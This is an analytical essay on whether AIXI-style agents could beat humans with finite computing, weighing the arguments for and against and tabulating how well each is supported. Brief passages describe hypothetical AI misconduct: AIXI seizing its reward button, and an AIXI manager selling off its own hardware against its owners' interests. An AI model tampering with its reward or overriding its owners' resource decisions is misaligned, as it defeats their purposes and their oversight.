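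To cooperate with its copy in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has to treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions together with their observations. Such an agent might give equal weight to "agents like me cooperate here" and "agents like me defect here". Supposing that it cooperates rules out the second hypothesis, and supposing that it defects rules out the first, so it expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues show that this kind of reasoning allows forms of cooperation that agents separate from their environment cannot reach.

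Self-AIXI, the agent that Catt and colleagues introduced, also predicts its own actions. After a few episodes of overheating, it could learn that it acts badly when its processor is hot. But it assumes that its policy and its environment are independent, so it can't use its own choice to predict what a copy of itself will choose.

Wyeth and Hutter drop that assumption by applying Solomonoff's prior directly to the joint sequence of actions and observations. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never reliably learns even an environment that returns each action as the reward. Those sequences are not computable, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one. But if the predictor's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment that continues forever, whatever actions the agent takes.

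### How many practical tasks do these failures affect?

An AIXI that writes messages would rarely fail in these ways, because its words seldom affect its own computer. It might sometimes negotiate with another AIXI, but the two would not be exact copies because they would have different histories. If they dealt with each other often, each could learn how the other responds. The situation is similar for driverless cars that meet at a narrow junction.

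A robot arm could crush its own power cable or block a cooling vent. Engineers can prevent most such accidents by keeping the computer in another room and giving the arm no control over the computer's power or cooling.

All these tasks are harder to assign to an agent that can reach its own reward channel. Bensinger expects AIXI to eventually try to seize the reward button. Hutter thought it would probably avoid tampering with its reward if doing so didn't improve its long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs. A machine that held down the button would be useless to its employer, but it wouldn't meet Yudkowsky's challenge, because it would receive the maximum reward.

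Running a business is the everyday task most vulnerable to this problem, because a manager decides how much to spend on the computer that makes the decisions. Suppose a firm spends $4 million a year on AIXI's hardware. AIXI would expect to save $2 million by selling half the hardware, and would not expect its decisions to become slower or worse. If profits then fell, it would attribute the loss to the decisions themselves, as the overheated robot did. The owners could prevent this by controlling the computing budget themselves, but a competent human manager would not need that restriction.

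## Which arguments support the claim, and where does it rest on intuition?

No argument for the claim shows that AIXI could outperform humans on a physically possible computer. The arguments start from sound premises, such as AIXI's optimality or the efficiency of the human brain, but each also relies on an assumption about how fast an agent improves with more computing power. Nobody has proved or measured that rate, so the claim rests on intuition there. The usual arguments against the claim also have gaps, because they depend on calculations that critics seldom made.

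### From unlimited computing to a vast amount

The simplest argument has two premises:

1. With unlimited computing, AIXI is the best possible agent.
2. An agent that is the best with unlimited computing is very good with a vast amount.

If both are true, a large enough computer running something close to AIXI would outperform people. *Implications of the Theory of Universal Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the two cases as one. It describes a hypothetical "infinite or near-infinite Turing Machine", on which a fairly simple brute-force algorithm would be optimal.

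The first premise, that AIXI is optimal, is doubtful. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter wrote that their results undermine all the optimality results then known for AIXI. But the argument would fail even if AIXI were optimal in every sense, because no finite amount of computing is close to infinite.

Suppose a task rewards the agent only for finding a 400-bit key, and no shortcut exists. With unlimited computing, the agent succeeds at once. The planet-sized computer has about a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of finding the key in a year. A computer that used the whole universe since the big bang would have a chance of about one half. The agent's performance is therefore almost zero on every machine from a pocket calculator to a planet-sized computer, and it becomes perfect only with more computation than the whole universe could have done since the big bang.

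Defenders of AIXI answer that people approximate impossible calculations all the time. A baker measures half a cup of water without counting the molecules, and an engineer estimates the area under a curve without adding infinitely many strips. But mathematicians know how quickly the engineer's error shrinks. For a smooth curve, doubling the number of strips usually cuts the error to about a quarter, so ten doublings cut it roughly a millionfold.

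No theorem gives such a rate for AIXI. Hutter described the major theoretical challenge as proving how much reward AIXI itself earns in a limited number of cycles, which is a simpler problem. On at least one universal machine, no program can calculate how long a near-optimal agent must run before it settles on an action.

### A person as one of AIXItl's candidates

AIXItl needs only finite computation, so an argument about it doesn't have to infer what a vast but finite computer could do from what an unlimited one could do. The argument's premises are that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its limits and that, if brains are computable, a person is such a program for some limits. With those limits, AIXItl would do at least as well as the person.

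Yudkowsky was looking for tasks at which AIXItl would fail, but he accepted this reasoning for one contest. It was the one Legg had guessed, recognising true statements that a formal system cannot prove. Yudkowsky expected AIXItl to far outperform humans with the same limits. He thought people who had correctly called a long series of such statements true would continue out of habit. Eventually they would call a statement about themselves true, such as "this person will never call this sentence true", and make it false. He expected AIXItl to look for a better rule as soon as it lost a reward.

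Under "the same limits" AIXItl still uses far more computation than the person, because the person is one program and AIXItl runs about 2*ˡ* of them. Even with a length limit of only 20 bits, that is about a million programs. To match that computation, the person would need more than 11 days to think about each decision that AIXItl makes in a second, or the help of a million copies.

This undermines the argument as a reason to expect anything from AIXItl in practice. Anyone who had a program that reproduced a competent person, and a computer that could run AIXItl with that program among its candidates, could instead run 2*ˡ* copies of the person. The copies could divide the work and check one another. AIXItl follows one program per cycle and discards the others' suggestions. Its advantage is that nobody has to know beforehand which program is competent.

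The theorem also compares what programs can prove about their future reward, and a person can prove very little. Hutter thought that AIXItl resembled a person who considers several responses, estimates their consequences and picks the best. He described its blind search as inferior to human thinking "only" in computing time, not in the quality of the result, but computing time decides whether AIXItl could outperform a person on a physically possible computer.

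### The estimate that the exponent is small

One participant in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* expected human-level intelligence on silicon and wrote that "the exponent can be sufficiently small". The participant gave no figure for the exponent and no method for finding one, and conceded that the computation required would begin to climb steeply sooner rather than later.

If the exponent is AIXItl's *l*, the estimate is almost certainly wrong. With a brain's worth of computing for each program and one second per cycle, the largest data centre of 2026 could handle programs of up to 21 bits, so a program that could do a person's job would have to fit into less than three characters of text.

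On a more charitable reading, the exponent counts only the new bits a learner must find at each step. Suppose a learner has a library of 1,000 useful routines, and the solution to its next problem combines two of them. There are a million ordered pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 20 bits, however long the routines are.

Some program searches do work this way. Hutter calls Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which can reuse programs it found earlier, the first practical version of universal search. It learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks. Solving the puzzle with thirty disks takes more than a billion moves, so nobody could find the solution by trying sequences of moves, but a program of a few lines can generate it.

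On this reading, the estimate could be right about some learning programs but would still be wrong about AIXItl, which keeps no library and has to find the whole program in one step.

### A planet's worth of computing

In an online debate in 2014, a defender of AIXI said that anyone could download an inefficient, subhuman general intelligence, MC-AIXI-CTW, and that making it superhuman would take only a planet's worth of computing. The defender reasoned that the program already learns games without knowing the rules and improves with more computing, so with enough computing it must overtake people.

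By a rough calculation, a planet-sized computer would add little. If the 2010 workstation performed 10¹¹ operations per second, the planet-sized computer would be about 10³¹ (roughly 2¹⁰³) times as fast. It could simulate about 2¹¹² futures for each action, instead of the 500 used in Pacman. The robot arm with six joints has 2⁴⁸ possible commands, and the search has to try every command once before repeating any. The computer could therefore try all sequences of two commands, or a fifth of a second of movement, but not all sequences of three.

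The extra speed would improve the program's predictions even less, because they are limited by its lack of experience. One participant in the debate, who had implemented MC-AIXI-CTW, suspected that a planet-sized computer would not be enough.

Another participant parodied this argument by saying that a simple program could list every possible brain, including those of everyone who has died, so by the same logic resurrection only requires faster computers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the resurrection program would have no way to identify the right brain, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW can use its rewards to detect when it is doing better. But the parody does show a weakness in the original argument, which treats the required computing as an engineering detail without calculating it.

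A third participant objected that people had been promising to scale up crude general AI since the field began, and that it had never happened. It has since happened with neural networks, which have gone from doing simple tasks to doing a considerable share of paid remote work, largely because developers trained bigger ones on more data. Their success doesn't show that MC-AIXI-CTW would improve as much, because each method improves with computing at its own rate. The only published measurements of MC-AIXI-CTW come from small games, and the argument extends them across 31 powers of ten to a completely different kind of work.

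### What the human brain shows

The same defender of AIXI asked how people could think if intelligence required galaxies of computing. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If a computer could do everything a brain does, some program achieves human-level performance with modest resources.

That conclusion is sound, and it refutes the claim that physics forbids human-level AI. But it concerns the brain's algorithm, not AIXItl's. If AIXItl ran on hardware as efficient as a brain, with 20 watts for each program, the Sun's entire output would be enough for programs of up to 84 bits, and 100 bits would require about 66,000 Suns.

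Hutter suggested that the brain's example might be even less encouraging because evolution, having tested an enormous number of organisms, may have stored something in human genes that guides reasoning and is very hard to rediscover. He compared it to the number Ω, whose first *n* binary digits contain the answers to about 2*ⁿ* questions that no general procedure can settle. The first 30 digits would be enough to answer about a billion of them, but the time needed to calculate the digits from scratch grows faster than any computable function.

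If genes contain something comparable, a short and general algorithm might take far too long to become intelligent. Engineers could copy the information from genes or brains, but the most important part of the design would then come from evolution rather than a formula. Hutter raised this only as a possibility. Evolution produced genes on one planet in a finite time, so their contents cannot have required unlimited computing. But evolution built on its earlier successes, which AIXItl does not do when it searches for programs.

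### Is AIXItl's guarantee a tautology?

Critics of AIXItl often argue that it is just brute force. In one version, they say that trying everything is the best method only when a failed attempt reveals nothing about the remaining candidates, which is rarely true of practical problems. On this view, the theorem that no program within the same limits can beat AIXItl is almost a tautology, and a programmer could easily make a better agent for the real world by building in a little knowledge of physics.

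AIXI cannot be brute force, as one reply points out, because its equation specifies no algorithm. The equation defines the best action without giving a method for finding it, just as "the shortest route to Paris" defines a route. But the reply doesn't apply to AIXItl, because Hutter's procedure does specify a method, which begins by writing out every possible proof.

AIXI gives more weight to worlds that shorter programs produce, so critics are mistaken if they think it treats all possible worlds as equally likely. An agent that did so could not learn. If all sequences of 20 bits were equally likely, the chance of another zero would be one half even after 19 zeros. The universal prior gives much more weight to another zero because a shorter program produces it. Both AIXI and AIXItl therefore learn about the world from what they observe, but AIXItl does not learn from its own search. When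 one program does badly, it still runs all the programs that differ from it by a single bit.

Hutter called the idea of running every program elementary and compared it to monkeys at typewriters. The new part was the rule for choosing among the programs, which prevents them from overestimating how well they will do. This rule makes the theorem more than a tautology, but it doesn't shorten the search.

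The brute-force objection also does not by itself refute the original claim, which is about beating humans. It shows that better agents than AIXItl exist, but a wasteful method can still beat humans. Deep Blue won at chess by examining vastly more positions than its human opponent. The objection therefore depends on how wasteful AIXItl is. The critics in these debates did not calculate the limits that settle this, which are 20 bits on the sugar cube and 119 bits on the ultimate laptop.

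### Do hard problems stop everyone?

Another objection comes from computational complexity theory. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no known method solves every case of one quickly. One sceptic wrote that any computable approximation of Solomonoff's method looked like an attempt to solve an NP-hard problem by brute force, and concluded that this would never be a viable route to general AI.

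Defenders of the claim reply that if computational hardness ruled out AIXI, it would rule out every other way of making good decisions too. Businesses still operate when some of their problems are NP-hard. Both sides agree that freight companies, for example, succeed by solving enough cases well enough. Defenders say an approximation of AIXI would do the same. Sceptics object that this use of "approximation" makes the word meaningless, because a method could qualify without ever coming close to what AIXI does.

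Gwern Branwen gives the fullest version of the defender's reply in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He responds to the view that hard problems will keep all AI weak by listing ways around the difficulty. A program can accept a nearly optimal answer, specialise in the cases that actually occur, or change the problem, as warehouses do by painting lines on the floor for their robots.

His best example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a set of places. Computers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 places, although the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1.9 million cities around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest.

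Human experts rely on similar compromises. Describing the exact quantum state of 28 electrons at ten points in each dimension takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore solve a simpler equation for the density of the electrons, and accept that its results for some properties of a material can be wrong by a factor of two. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots would not have to solve every hard problem to defeat humanity. They would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better rules of thumb than evolution provided.

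This reply succeeds for AI in general, since hard problems limit both humans and machines, and whichever uses its computing more efficiently will do better. But AIXItl is inefficient, because to use a person's rule of thumb it must run the program that contains the rule along with about 2*ˡ* others.

Branwen also argues that a powerful agent can obtain more computing power. That helps when the work grows slowly with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a million times as much computing power lets a machine handle a problem 1,000 times as large. For AIXItl, the same increase adds 20 bits to the length of the longest program it can consider.

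### What Hutter says AIXI is for

Hutter's case for AIXI doesn't depend on anyone building AIXItl. He wrote in 2003 that a direct implementation would be possible, at best, in toy environments, and that removing the factor 2*ˡ* while keeping the method universal would almost certainly be very difficult. He acknowledged that he seemed to have moved the problem of AI to a different level instead of solving it in practice, but claimed to have reduced it to "(mere) computational questions", since AIXI leaves nothing else undefined.

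Hutter has kept to this position. In *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents* (2016), he again says that the theory reduces all the conceptual problems of AI to computational ones. *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* lists his November 2024 talk on the safety of superintelligence, whose abstract describes the theory as a mathematical account of the ultimate artificial superintelligence.

Jan, a member of the AGI mailing list, took notes on several of Hutter's recorded talks. In the talks, Hutter says researchers should first define intelligence without limits on computing, make sure the definition is right, and then approximate it. Afterwards, if they still want to, they can develop a theory of intelligence with limited resources. Hutter joked that he had left out the limits because he was "not smart enough to come up with a resource bounded theory". When another member objected that good approximations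 were intractable beyond toy problems, Jan agreed and said AIXI was an inspiration and not a solution.

In 2012 Hutter called AIXI a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at. Such a standard can be useful even if no program can meet it. For example, Solomonoff's theory of prediction is also incomputable, but it led to the minimum description length principle, a practical method that chooses the statistical model allowing the shortest description of the data.

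Hutter also used the theory to set a measurable goal. His Human Knowledge Compression Contest rewards people who compress text from Wikipedia into a smaller file. A compressor uses about one bit for a character it gave a probability of one half, and about four bits for one it gave a probability of one sixteenth, so a smaller file requires better predictions. One defender in the online debates made a similar case for the whole approach, arguing that it reduces general intelligence to predicting sequences and that engineers are more likely to make progress when they can measure success.

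Hutter made one forecast about practical performance. In 2012 he thought it feasible that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could learn hundreds of arcade games by trial and error, and he suggested virtual worlds and selected real-world problems as the next tests. He was right that one learning program could master many games, as a single program from Google DeepMind learned dozens of Atari games in 2015. But that program was not a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW, since it used a neural network and had neither a context tree nor a search through possible futures.

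### Proved, calculated, extrapolated and felt

The statements on both sides differ greatly in how well anyone has supported them:

| Support | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | AIXI has the highest expected reward under its own prior | Follows from its definition |
| Proved | AIXItl can justify at least as high a claim about reward as any program within its limits | Hutter's theorem |
| Calculated | AIXItl does about 2*ˡ* times as much computing as any one of its programs | Its procedure |
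| Calculated | With a brain's worth of computing per program, the ultimate laptop could run programs of up to 119 bits | Lloyd's speed limit and a rough estimate for the brain |
| Extrapolated | With unlimited computing and a record of human life, AIXI would beat people at most tasks | The theorems, plus a judgement that the prior suits the real world |
| Extrapolated | No program short enough for AIXItl could learn a trade quickly | The length of known programs |
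| Extrapolated | MC-AIXI-CTW would be superhuman on a planet-sized computer | Scores in small games |
| Felt | A vast amount of computing is nearly as good as an unlimited amount | No known rate of improvement |
| Felt | The exponent is small enough for human-level intelligence on silicon | One person's estimate |

The case against AIXItl therefore also relies on extrapolation. A 100-bit program that learned a trade at the speed of a brain, and could prove high claims about its reward, would vindicate those who felt that the exponent was small. Nobody has found one, and the evidence favours the sceptics. But proving that no such program exists would be very hard, because there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits and no general method can determine what each of them would eventually do.
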